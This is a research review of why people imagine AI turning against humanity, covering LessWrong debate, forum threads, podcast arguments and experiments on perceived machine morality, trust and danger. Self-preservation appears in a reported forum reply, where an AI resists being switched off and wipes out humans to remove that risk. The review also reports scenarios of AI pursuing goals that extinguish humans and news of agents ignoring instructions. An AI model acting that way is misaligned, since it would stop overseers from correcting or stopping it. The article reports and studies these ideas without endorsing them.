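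### How specialists argue with each other

Writers on LessWrong, where AI risk has been a central subject for well over a decade, tend to explain the danger without referring to the machine's feelings. A study of 884 posts about AI risk and alignment, from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, found two main ways of describing the danger. The more abstract is that a future AI's own plans lead to human extinction, often as a by-product, and the more tangible is that people misuse existing systems, for example to write malware.

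These specialists, too, responded to the AI that existed at the time. After ChatGPT's release, the share of their posts that leaned towards tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The researchers think this simple measure overstates the change, but stricter ones also showed a shift.

One of the abstract posts argues that the danger comes from the plan an AI follows, whether or not the AI is self-aware. According to the post, a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out. In the Reddit comments, by contrast, consciousness was the leading topic. LessWrong's users are not typical of the public, though, and over half of the 558 surveyed in 2023 worked in computing.

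LessWrong also produced a well-known story about an AI that judges people. In 2010 a user called Roko imagined a superintelligence devoted to human flourishing and the end of suffering. It would punish everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped build it, because the threat would encourage people to build it sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, banned the topic and said the post had caused psychological damage to some readers. The same anthropologist describes members who compared the idea with what they had heard about God in Sunday school.

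This machine wants humanity to flourish and condemns individuals who fail to help, unlike one that wants humanity gone. But the reaction suggests that people with a technical education can still be frightened by a machine that holds them to account.

The most systematic study of how people reason about AI risk is *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong. It covers guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, who have unusual access to the subject. They include Yann LeCun, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The researchers used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, with the premises behind them, from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk,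 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

The pessimists relied heavily on the side-effect account. One leading explanation, from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue a future with no place for humans. Some optimists replied that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to harm anyone, because engineers design it, whereas evolution shaped living things. That reply addresses the fear that AI would want to dominate humans, so the two sides were partly discussing different fears.

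Most of the disagreement was about what will happen and what causes what. Differences over values made up 11.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk, less than the 16.6% expected from their share of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The judgement motive, by contrast, centres on a value judgement attributed to the machine, so an analysis of lay people's arguments might find a very different pattern.

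The method would suit such arguments because it is also meant to recover premises that speakers leave out. Even among the podcast guests, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. For example, someone who says "it will see what we have done to the planet" is assuming that the machine would care about the damage.

### The motives in ordinary threads

Ordinary discussion threads contain examples of the judgement, self-defence and domination motives. The examples below show that people offer these reasons, but not how many people do.

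A commenter in one thread listed eight ways in which AI could end up killing people. In one, the AI comes to care more about other species than humans do, and objects to all the killing. This is the usual form of the judgement motive, in which the AI blames humanity for its behaviour. In another, the AI sees how much people suffer and decides that the merciful thing is to prevent any more people from existing. Here the AI also judges humanity, but it concludes that human life is not worth living, so people could not change its mind by behaving better.

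The domination motive appeared further down the list, in a scenario where an AI becomes selfish because its makers wanted it to share their politics, and comes to think it is superior and entitled. The remaining items included terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, which is misuse, and a solar flare that changes a single bit of computer memory from "don't" to "do". Someone replied that all eight were terrifying and seemed realistic.

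The reply is a warning for anyone who wants to sort people by motive. Someone who finds eight explanations equally believable does not favour the judgement motive over the others, and may agree with whichever one an interviewer mentions. The commenter who wrote the list also may not have been a lay person, since they claimed to talk to leading AI safety researchers nearly every day.

A second thread comes from a forum for making fun of LessWrong and its circle. A user asked for a good-faith explanation of how an "evil AI that destroys humanity" would come about. The first answer pointed to *I, Robot*, in which robots with sensible safeguards enslave people to protect them from themselves. These robots also judge humanity and conclude that it cannot look after itself, but they mean to keep it alive.

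Further down, somebody suggested a rule that any human may switch the AI off. Another user raised the self-defence motive, answering that the AI would put enormous effort into making this impossible and would wipe people out as soon as it could to remove the risk. A third gave the side-effect account, in which the AI need not hate anyone and would simply value something else. Other users thought the whole subject a distraction, and one said the Facebook News Feed was already the destructive AI.

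The person who asked began with the word "evil", and several replies replaced it with something else. Someone counting the motives in this thread would get different results from the question than from the answers.

### "It would treat us as we treat animals"

Another everyday argument is that humans treat less intelligent animals, such as cows and chickens, as they please, so a machine more intelligent than humans would do the same to us. Zhu and colleagues found users comparing humans to livestock in this way on the boards they studied. The users' main point was that people may be no better able to control a much more intelligent system than cattle are to control farmers. The users concluded that developers should proceed "slowly and carefully".

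The argument from how humans treat animals is easy to follow because it requires no knowledge of computers and everyone already knows how the animals fared. But it doesn't imply any one motive for the AI. People's predictions depend on which animals they have in mind and why they think humans treat them that way.

Taken literally, the livestock comparison is a poor argument for extinction. Farmers keep cattle because cattle are useful, and they breed them in large numbers and don't disapprove of them. An AI that treated people like livestock would keep them in a kind of captivity, but only as long as it had a use for them.

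Wolves fit the self-defence motive better. People wiped them out over large areas because wolves killed sheep, and sometimes because people were afraid of them. An AI that saw humans as dangerous competitors would be in a similar position to those people. The ants on a building site fit the side-effect account, because the builders have nothing against them and may never notice them. The horses that Soares mentions also fit this account.

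The analogy can also be about justice. A person may think that humans have treated animals cruelly and that an AI would punish them for it. This judgement motive is close to the commenter's idea of a machine that feels more for other species than people do. In this version, the AI attacks humans because it is morally better than they are, whereas an AI that farmed people would be acting as humans do, and no better.

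A short comment such as "it will treat us the way we treat animals" can express several different reasons. The speaker may mean that power corrupts machines as it corrupts people, or that humanity will get what it deserves. Asking what would happen if humans became kind to animals would help to tell these two apart. If the speaker means that humanity deserves punishment, the danger should shrink, because the AI would have less to condemn. If the speaker means only that the strong use the weak, kindness to animals would change nothing, unless the AI learns how to behave by copying people.

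### The missing count

No representative study appears to have measured how many people expect an AI to judge humanity and decide to remove it. Surveys with closed questions measure whether people expect disaster, but not what motive they expect the AI to have. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), for example, 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least one in twenty agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of people using an obedient AI to kill, and others may have agreed with any statement they were shown.

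The open-ended studies do record reasons, but their questions cover something other than why an AI would turn against humanity, they group different motives together, or their samples do not represent the public. The closest thing to a count of reasons is the sorting of *New York Times* comments described earlier. The four readers who thought humanity would perhaps deserve it were giving their own judgment, not predicting what a machine would conclude.

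Whether people "often" believe AI would turn against humanity because it would see how badly humans behave depends on what "often" means. If it means that anyone who discusses AI with the public will come across the idea, the claim is plausible, and people in the threads do express it. If it means that a large share of the public believes it, there is no good evidence for or against it. Personal experience is a poor guide to how common the belief is, because a striking argument about climate change and extinct species is easier to remember than ten people who said they had a bad feeling about AI.

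The Pew Research Center results suggest that the judgement motive is not what most worried Americans think of first. Many might still agree with it if asked, just as far more people call AI a threat to human survival when a pollster names that threat than when they have to think of it themselves. A proper study would need to measure both how readily people think of the judgement motive and how many accept it.

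A study could first ask a representative sample whether AI might wipe out humanity, then ask those who say yes to describe how and why. An interviewer would have to follow up on vague answers, for instance by asking whether the AI would still want people gone if it could repair the climate without harming them. Respondents should see a list of motives only after that, and they should be allowed to choose several or none.

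Interviewing enough people in this way used to be very expensive, but AI interviewers have made it much cheaper. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's AI system Claude interviewed users from 159 countries in 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Those people had all chosen to use Claude, so their answers cannot be taken to represent the public's. The same technique with a representative sample could supply the missing count, provided that the interviewer did not suggest the answer. An AI interviewer would need especially careful testing before it asked people why AI might want to kill them.

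## Do people think a smarter machine would be a more moral one?

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett found this in all nine experiments they published together in June 2026. Participants usually trusted the more intelligent AI more as well, but they did not reliably think it was safer, and in several experiments they thought it was more dangerous.

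The everyday story about an AI that condemns humanity assumes that a very intelligent machine would care about right and wrong. A machine with no morals would have no reason to blame people for driving species extinct. So the belief that intelligence brings morality could make the story more convincing, but it could also make it less convincing, because a machine that cares about others seems likely to leave people alone.

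When Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they doubted the risk of extinction, hardly any wrote that a highly intelligent machine would be too wise or too kind to hurt people. But the experiments suggest that many people lean toward this view when asked directly.

### Tom and OmegaAI

Four of the nine experiments were pilots and five were main studies, all with participants from the United Kingdom. Myers and Everett preregistered them, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, although their supplementary material is inconsistent about one study.

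The main studies all use Tom, the imaginary man, and OmegaAI, the imaginary AI. In the simpler design, each participant reads that experts have rated one of them very high or very low on a single trait. Intelligence here means the ability to reason, learn, understand the world and solve problems. That definition doesn't include treating others well, so participants who rate the intelligent character as more moral are making that connection themselves.

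In the other design, participants rate the same character twice. They first rate Tom or OmegaAI after reading that the character has very low intelligence. They then read that a breakthrough (a new pill for Tom or an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI) quickly makes the character vastly more intelligent, and they rate it again. In the simpler design, people might assume that whoever built a very intelligent AI had also taken care to make it behave well. The breakthrough story addresses this weakness by changing only the character's intelligence. However, people who answer the same questions twice can guess what the researchers are looking for.

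In both designs, participants rated OmegaAI as more moral when it was intelligent. On a scale from one to seven, the unintelligent OmegaAI received an average morality rating of 2.55, and the intelligent one received 3.49, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader from the intelligent AI group would give a higher moral rating than one from the other group roughly seven times in ten. In the breakthrough version, OmegaAI's average rose from 2.43 to 3.54.

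Tom's moral rating also rose with his intelligence, but only from 3.99 to 4.22 after his pill. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, but that a machine would have to work out right and wrong by reasoning.

Participants thought that intelligence would improve a machine's morals, but not enough to bring them up to an ordinary human standard. The average of 3.49 is still below the middle of the scale. Myers and Everett also asked people to compare the character with an average person, from minus three (much less moral) to plus three (much more moral), and the highly intelligent OmegaAI scored minus 0.76.

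### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A participant who calls an AI "more moral" might mean only that it knows more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgements, from moral motivation, caring about acting well. A highly intelligent psychopath may know exactly what other people consider wrong and not care. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to understand moral rules better, but according to the orthogonality thesis, it need not care more about following them.

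Two further studies, with 353 and 362 participants, measured competence and motivation with three questions each. For competence, participants judged how well the character understood moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they judged how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Participants also read a narrower definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal the character is working towards. This is close to how AI safety researchers use the word, and it doesn't specify the character's goals.

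Participants still expected the more intelligent AI to care more. In the study that compared separate groups, OmegaAI's average for moral competence was 2.08 when it was unintelligent and 4.01 when it was intelligent, and its averages for moral motivation were 2.77 and 4.03. In the breakthrough version, its moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51, slightly above the level people expected of an average person. The increase was about twice as large as Tom's.

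The last study, with 365 participants, asked the question directly. People read about the breakthrough and moved a slider to show how it would change each trait, from minus 50 (drastically reduced) to plus 50 (drastically increased). On average they expected OmegaAI's intelligence to rise by 43 points, its moral competence by 19 and its moral motivation by 14. So when asked directly, people say that extra intelligence would make a machine care more, although they expect the change to be moderate.

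The halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of someone in every other respect, could be a simpler explanation for some of these results. Myers and Everett argue that it cannot explain all of them, because participants drew distinctions that a general good impression would not produce. For example, they expected intelligence to raise competence more than motivation, and to affect Tom and OmegaAI differently.

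### More trusted, but not clearly safer

The ratings of danger did not follow the ratings of morality. The table gives average ratings of the AI, on a scale from one to seven, in eight of the experiments. The first number in each pair is for the less intelligent AI and the second is for the more intelligent one.

| Study | What participants read | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
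| Pilot A | Experts predict that AI will never match humans, or will surpass them | 2.57, 3.20 | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 |
| Pilot B | OmegaAI fails or succeeds at vaccine research | 2.72, 3.65 | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Pilot C | An AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | 3.22, 3.46 | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | 2.68, 3.12 | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 |
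| Study 1a | OmegaAI has very low or extremely high intelligence | 2.55, 3.49 | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 |
| Study 1b | OmegaAI has very low intelligence, then a breakthrough | 2.43, 3.54 | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 |
| Study 2a | OmegaAI is very bad or extremely good at achieving goals | 2.77, 4.03 (motivation) | 2.51, 4.48 | 4.60, 4.49 |
| Study 2b | OmegaAI is very bad at achieving goals, then a breakthrough | 2.76, 4.51 (motivation) | 2.48, 4.52 | 4.68, 4.31 |

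Perceived danger rose clearly in three of the pilots and did not clearly change in three of the main studies. It fell slightly in the other two experiments, but the evidence for both falls is weak. In the vaccine pilot, the intelligent AI had also just done something useful for humanity, so Myers and Everett described intelligence more generally afterwards.

The slider study isn't in the table because it used a different scale. On average, its participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI 18 points more trustworthy and 13 points more dangerous. Study 2b used nearly the same story, but perceived danger fell a little. So even the direction of the effect on perceived danger can depend on whether people rate an AI before and after a change or estimate the change itself.

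The AI's starting intelligence also seems to matter. In the main studies, the less intelligent OmegaAI was very unintelligent, and people already thought it fairly dangerous, perhaps because they pictured a machine that makes bad mistakes. In Pilots C and D, the AI started out about as intelligent as the chatbots people knew and then became superintelligent. Its moral rating rose by only 0.24 and 0.44 points, while its danger rating rose by 0.83 and 0.89.

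These two pilots come closest to testing what people expect from a machine far more intelligent than the ones they know. They suggest that much of the perceived moral improvement in the main studies comes from the step between an incompetent AI and a capable one. Between capable and superintelligent, people see a small moral gain and a larger increase in danger.

### Two opposed effects of intelligence

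Myers and Everett explain the mixed results on danger by saying that intelligence affects people's fear in two opposite ways. A more intelligent AI seems more dangerous because it can do more, including more damage, but less dangerous because people expect it to care more about avoiding harm. If the two effects are about equally strong, perceived danger hardly changes.

Trust is different because both effects increase it. People have more confidence in an AI that is good at its job and in one that means well. This would explain how the same AI can seem both more trustworthy and more dangerous. A widely used questionnaire about trust in automation counts expecting harm as a lack of trust, but these results suggest that researchers should measure trust and expected harm separately.

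The slider study offers some support for this explanation. Among people who expected the same change in moral competence, those who expected a larger gain in moral motivation expected a smaller increase in danger, about a third of a point less for each extra point of motivation. Expected changes in competence had no clear link to expected danger. The link with motivation was weak, though, and fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers left competence out of the calculation.

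Nobody measured how much damage participants thought the AI could do, which is the other half of the explanation. Without that measurement, the explanation fits any result, because two opposed effects of unknown strength could produce a rise, a fall or no change. Future studies could test it by asking participants separately what the AI would be able to do and what it would want to do.

If Myers and Everett are right, assuming that intelligence brings good motives makes people less afraid of smart machines than they would otherwise be, and could lead them to underestimate the risk. Philosophers disagree about how much, if anything, you can actually infer about a machine's motives from its intelligence.

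### How this fits with fear of a hostile AI

If people think intelligence makes a machine more moral, it is odd that so many of them can also easily imagine an intelligent machine wiping out humanity. Both could be true in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is that different people hold the two beliefs. Both averages would rise if some participants expected a much kinder machine while others expected no moral change and far more danger. In the slider study, danger ratings rose by an average of 13 points, but the changes had a standard deviation of 28, so a sizeable minority probably expected the danger to fall. The data from all nine experiments are deposited with the UK Data Service (Everett, 2026, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*), so anyone with access could check whether the people who raised their moral ratings most after the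 breakthrough were the same people who raised their danger ratings.

Another possibility is that capability frightens people whatever the motive behind it. You might have no doubts about a neighbour's character and still not want him to keep explosives in the garage. Smarter humans worried participants as well. After his pill, Tom seemed slightly more moral, but his danger rating went up from 3.34 to 3.98. (The article says in places that intelligence made humans seem less dangerous, but the averages in Myers and Everett's supplement don't show this in any of the studies.)

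Further support comes from four experiments in which some participants read about a very moral OmegaAI instead of a very intelligent one. Its danger rating was between 4.0 and 4.2 in all four, about the middle of the scale. In the two pilots where an ordinary AI became "super moral", perceived danger did not fall. A very moral Tom was rated 1.98 in one study and 3.15 in another. People seem less reassured by good character in a machine than in a man. They may think that a well-meaning machine could still malfunction or be misused, and would count those risks when rating how "dangerous" it is.

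People may expect a morally superior machine to judge humans harshly, which is the possibility closest to the everyday story. If so, they could fear the AI because they believe it would be better than us and would therefore want us gone.

No study appears to have tested this, though research on vegetarians shows something similar between humans. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), Minson and Monin asked 47 students who ate meat to rate people's morality from minus three to plus three. The students gave themselves an average of 1.60, but expected vegetarians who saw what they ate to give them minus 0.47. They saw only a small moral difference between vegetarians and other people, but expected vegetarians to see one about nine times as large. The more they expected vegetarians to feel superior, the more negative the words they associated with vegetarians.

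People expect those with stricter morals to look down on them, and they resent it. But resentment is very different from fear, and nobody in the study worried that vegetarians would attack them. To fear a morally superior machine, a person must also believe that it would act on its low opinion of them and have the power to do so.

Other research suggests that people expect a machine to make colder moral decisions than a human would. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) showed participants how four advisors responded to several versions of a dilemma in which a man can prevent an explosion only by killing a colleague at random. When asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of the 377 participants picked the one who always recommended the killing, about twice what random guessing would produce. A participant in *A phenomenon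 of AI-conformity* (2026) described an AI as "a soulless machine that mathematically calculates" how many people it is better to save.

A machine that always sacrifices the few for the many might sacrifice humanity if it counted animals or future generations as "the many". But the participants only read about people saving other people. They also tended to disagree with the advisor who always recommended the sacrifice, so they were not picturing a machine with better morals than their own.

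Some evidence also counts against the idea of a harsh judge. In six of the nine experiments, people rated even the more intelligent AI as less moral than an average human, so most of them were probably not imagining a morally superior machine. In the slider study, people who expected the AI to care more tended to see less danger, whereas a fear of harsh judgement should have produced the opposite pattern. However, the questions about caring, helping and fairness didn't say towards whom, so an AI desperate to protect animals from people would still score well on avoiding harm.

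### An experiment that would test the idea of a harsh judge

The experiments so far have varied how intelligent or how moral the AI is. To test whether people expect an AI to judge humanity harshly, an experiment would also have to vary how humans behave, because the AI would need something to condemn them for.

Participants could read about a future AI that is far more intelligent than any person and controls, for example, power stations and food supplies. Its abilities would be the same in every version. One version would not describe its values. In another, the AI would care deeply about human beings, and in a third it would care equally about every creature that can suffer. Half of the participants would read that humanity was still heating the planet and treating farm animals cruelly, and the other half that it had largely stopped doing both.

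If people expect a moral machine to judge humans harshly, the AI that cares about all creatures should frighten them most, even more than the AI with no stated values, but mainly when humanity is behaving badly. If capability frightens people, they should rate the AI as very dangerous in every version, and humanity's behaviour should make little difference. Another group could read about a much less powerful AI with the same values, to check that reducing its power reduces the fear.

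A survey could easily adapt Minson and Monin's questions by asking participants how moral they think most people are and how moral the AI would think most people are, then asking the same two questions about the participants themselves. It should then ask what the AI would do about its opinion, since it might give advice, impose laws or do nothing. After an open question, the survey should ask separately about a deliberate attack, an accident and misuse.

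A second test could vary the order of the questions. In another study by Minson and Monin, 255 students who ate meat rated vegetarians slightly more negatively if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge them. If people also rate an AI as more dangerous after thinking about its opinion of humanity, expecting to be judged probably causes some of their fear.

Such an experiment would need a large sample, because it tests whether two conditions together matter more than either does alone. Myers and Everett, for example, recruited 850 people for a study with eight versions. The experiment would have to compare individual answers as well as averages, since some people may expect a harsh judge and others a kind one. It would show whether the idea can frighten people, but not how often they think of it on their own.

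### Doubts about machine morality

Other research shows more scepticism about moral machines. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from one ("not at all") to five ("extremely"), a little below the midpoint, "somewhat". The participants were also fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice.

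This is consistent with the British experiments, because someone can believe that intelligence improves a machine's morals and still doubt that any machine will overtake humans. Most of the British participants seemed to think much the same, since they usually placed even the more intelligent AI below an average person.

Earlier in the same survey, Aharoni and colleagues had shown the Americans ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, had written the other. The participants did not know this, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved. On average, they rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than the students', even though the researchers had picked the students' best answers. So people who doubted that a computer could surpass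 humans morally had just preferred a computer's moral reasoning.

Studies of moral advice show a similar split between what people say about AI and how they respond to it. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. Participants in Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* also rated human advisors as more trustworthy, yet AI advice on everyday dilemmas persuaded them just as much. This distrust may fade with experience, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes research in which people trusted AI's moral guidance more as they saw more of it.

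People may find a machine's morals more acceptable in some roles than in others. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compares AI that makes moral decisions with AI that checks whether people are keeping to moral standards. Respondents were more willing to accept the second kind, and 35% of those who considered it mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered an AI making decisions. But an AI with no interests of its own also can't be bribed or talked round, which might be less comforting to someone who thinks humanity would fail its checks.

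A 2022 study that Myers and Everett discuss found that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a person had gained it through brain technology, the opposite of what Myers and Everett found for AI. They suggest that altering a human seems unnatural in a way that improving a machine does not. But in their own study, Tom also became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill, and people rated him as slightly more moral afterwards, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

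### Limits of the experiments

Participants knew little about OmegaAI beyond the one trait they had read about, so they probably used that trait to rate its morals. In real life people also know which company built an AI, what it costs and whether it got their last question wrong, and any of these might matter more to them than its intelligence. The experiments show that people infer morality from intelligence when they have little else to go on, but not how much this inference affects their opinion of the AI systems they use.

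The study measured trust and perceived danger with one question each, so a participant who called OmegaAI dangerous might have been thinking of job losses, fraud committed with its help, or human extinction.

The 12-country study suggests that greater trust in human advisors extends well beyond Britain, but it did not test whether people elsewhere expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. According to Everett, the researchers collected the answers in 2023, when an AI "comparable to ChatGPT" meant a far less capable system than it does now.

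## Why do people picture AI as a rival with a will of its own?

People know more about other people than about almost anything else, and they use that knowledge to make sense of machines. Psychologists have several accounts of why this happens and when it makes a machine seem threatening, and experiments support parts of them. Americans rated AI as somewhat more harmful after reading about an AI that chooses its own goals, and they felt more threatened by robots after watching a very human-looking one that claimed to outdo people. Most of the effects were small, though, and the experiments did not measure whether people expect AI to wipe out humanity.

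### When people treat a machine like a person

Anthropomorphism varies a great deal between people and situations. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that people anthropomorphise more when their knowledge of humans comes to mind easily and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they badly want to understand what the thing will do, and when they want company.

A chatbot meets all three conditions. It writes fluent sentences and calls itself "I", which reminds people of a human. Its answers are hard to predict, and they matter to people who rely on them for work or medical advice. It is also available to talk when other people are asleep.

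The wish to understand is probably the most relevant condition for fear of AI. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz describes it as part of a general desire for control and predictability. If so, people should see more of a mind in things that surprise them, and Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found in *Making sense by making sentient* that unpredictability does increase anthropomorphism. For example, a thermostat's owner has no need to imagine its wishes while it keeps the room at 20 degrees, but she may well say it hates her if it switches the heating off on the coldest night of the year.

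Modern AI systems surprise even their builders, so the public has many opportunities to explain a system's behaviour by attributing desires to it. News reports about agents that ignore instructions create more of these opportunities.

This theory explains why people see a mind in a machine, but not why they expect that mind to be a rival. A lonely person who treats a chatbot as a companion is anthropomorphising it just as much as someone who thinks it is plotting against them. To explain the difference, we need to know which kinds of mind people find threatening.

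### Planning and feeling

When people judge how much of a mind something has, they seem to estimate its agency (the capacity to plan and act) separately from its experience (the capacity to sense and feel). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) traces this division to an earlier survey about the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents placed the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, and gave it about as much experience as a dead person.

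A rival needs agency, because it has to make plans and carry them out. It doesn't obviously need experience, since a machine could try to beat you without feeling anything.

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 American adults about 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 and rated each from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether it could make plans and work towards goals. Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy, got the highest agency rating of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken's. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

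So Americans did not think the AI products they knew had much of a will. AI systems have since become much better at acting on their own, and Americans might rate their agency higher today. Even so, most people who fear an AI rival are probably thinking of a future machine.

In the 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive within five years. One in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. ChatGPT's average rating can still be very low, because a minority can believe that machines have feelings while most people rate those feelings at zero.

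In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some respondents may have wanted to spare the machines from suffering, since 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so the 69% does not measure fear alone.

People also hold machines more responsible than the minds they attribute to them would seem to justify. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla in self-driving mode scored about as high as a chimpanzee and well above Cicero, though Cicero was rated higher than the Tesla for agency. Participants may have been thinking partly of how much damage a car can do, but the result suggests that people can blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

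### What happens when an AI chooses its own goals

In stories about AI, machines that start to act independently often start to feel as well. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues describe four experiments with 2,702 American adults that separated the two traits to find out which one people find threatening. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

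Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and summarises information. The autonomous version can turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze enters the room, it switches itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stays off until somebody needs another calculation. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards, while the version without sentience feels nothing.

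All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three of these questions, answered on a scale from one to seven, were about harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations.

| Participants | What the text varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
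|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | Autonomy only | Up by about half a point | Not tested |
| 256 | Sentience only | Not tested | Up by about half a point |
| 741 | Both | Up | No clear change |
| 1,451 | Both, without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" | Up very slightly | No clear change |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in every experiment, but only slightly. In the experiment that varied only autonomy, a random reader of the autonomous version would rate the harm higher than a random reader of the other version just under 60% of the time. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in harm ratings. Autonomy did not clearly affect support for bans on advanced AI in any experiment.

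Describing an AI as sentient raised perceived harm only when the text did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read about a machine with feelings assume that it also makes its own decisions. The ratings support this, since participants' estimate of Corion's autonomy rose by about 37 points out of 100 when they read only about its feelings. In a pilot study, people ranking the capacities that belong to sentience had also included free will. When the text specified how autonomous Corion was, readers had less to assume, and feelings no longer made AI seem more harmful.

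However, Pauketat and colleagues ran the later experiments after ChatGPT became famous, and they mention that the change in the news could also explain the difference.

If the first explanation is right, many people who say they fear a "conscious" AI are mainly afraid of one that follows its own plans. Telling them that a machine has no feelings would then reassure them only if they concluded that it has no plans either. That doesn't follow, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything.

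The overtime story is a rough test of the idea that people expect revenge. The sentient Corion had been treated unfairly and could presumably resent it, yet in the two larger experiments, people who read about this Corion saw no more harm in AI than other readers did. The test is rough because the questions were about AI in general. Someone might expect Corion to bear a grudge without changing their mind about AI as a whole, and the harm they had in mind could have been unemployment.

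### Robots as a rival group

Research on prejudice suggests another reason people see machines as rivals. People divide the world into groups they belong to and groups they don't, and they can feel threatened by an outside group in two ways. A realistic threat is to their own group's jobs, resources or physical safety, and an identity threat is to whatever makes their group distinctive. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) tested whether robots can provoke both in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*.

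The researchers made a four-minute documentary-style film that included a one-minute interview with a robot, and showed it to 311 Americans. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its own engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a robot. Both robots spoke the same words in the same voice. In half the films, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

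Viewers then rated their agreement with statements about robots in general on a scale from one to seven. One statement about realistic threat was that robots will endanger human safety and wellbeing in the long run. Another, about identity threat, was that advances in robotics challenge the essence of being human. The table gives the average ratings.

| Robot in the film | Claimed ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
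|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Better than humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | No comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Obvious robot | Better than humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Obvious robot | No comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android that outperformed humans raised both kinds of threat. Outperforming humans made no reliable difference for NAO, which looked like a robot, and looking human made no reliable difference when the film didn't compare the robot with people. People who watched the superior android were also less willing to support robotics research than people who watched the superior NAO.

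This result counts against the idea that people fear any machine that outperforms them. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see an obvious robot as a useful device under human control, however capable it is. An android that outperforms people could compete with them and would be hard to tell apart from them, so neither looks nor ability would still set humans apart.

The experiment used only two robots, so something else about Geminoid, such as a repulsive face, could have put viewers off. It is also unclear how the finding applies to chatbots, which have no skin or hair but write like people. Fluent language might have the same effect as a human face, but these films could not show that.

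Realistic threats and identity threats make people uneasy about AI for different reasons. A translator who expects to lose her job faces a realistic threat. A songwriter may feel an identity threat when a machine writes a moving song, even if nobody loses work over it. Neither threat requires the machine to want anything. Viewers who felt one threat also tended to feel the other, with a correlation of 0.65, so a person who talks about jobs may also be troubled by the loss of human uniqueness.

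Neither score measures how many people expect an attack. The questions about realistic threat cover unemployment as well as physical danger, and a robot can blur the line between humans and machines without being hostile.

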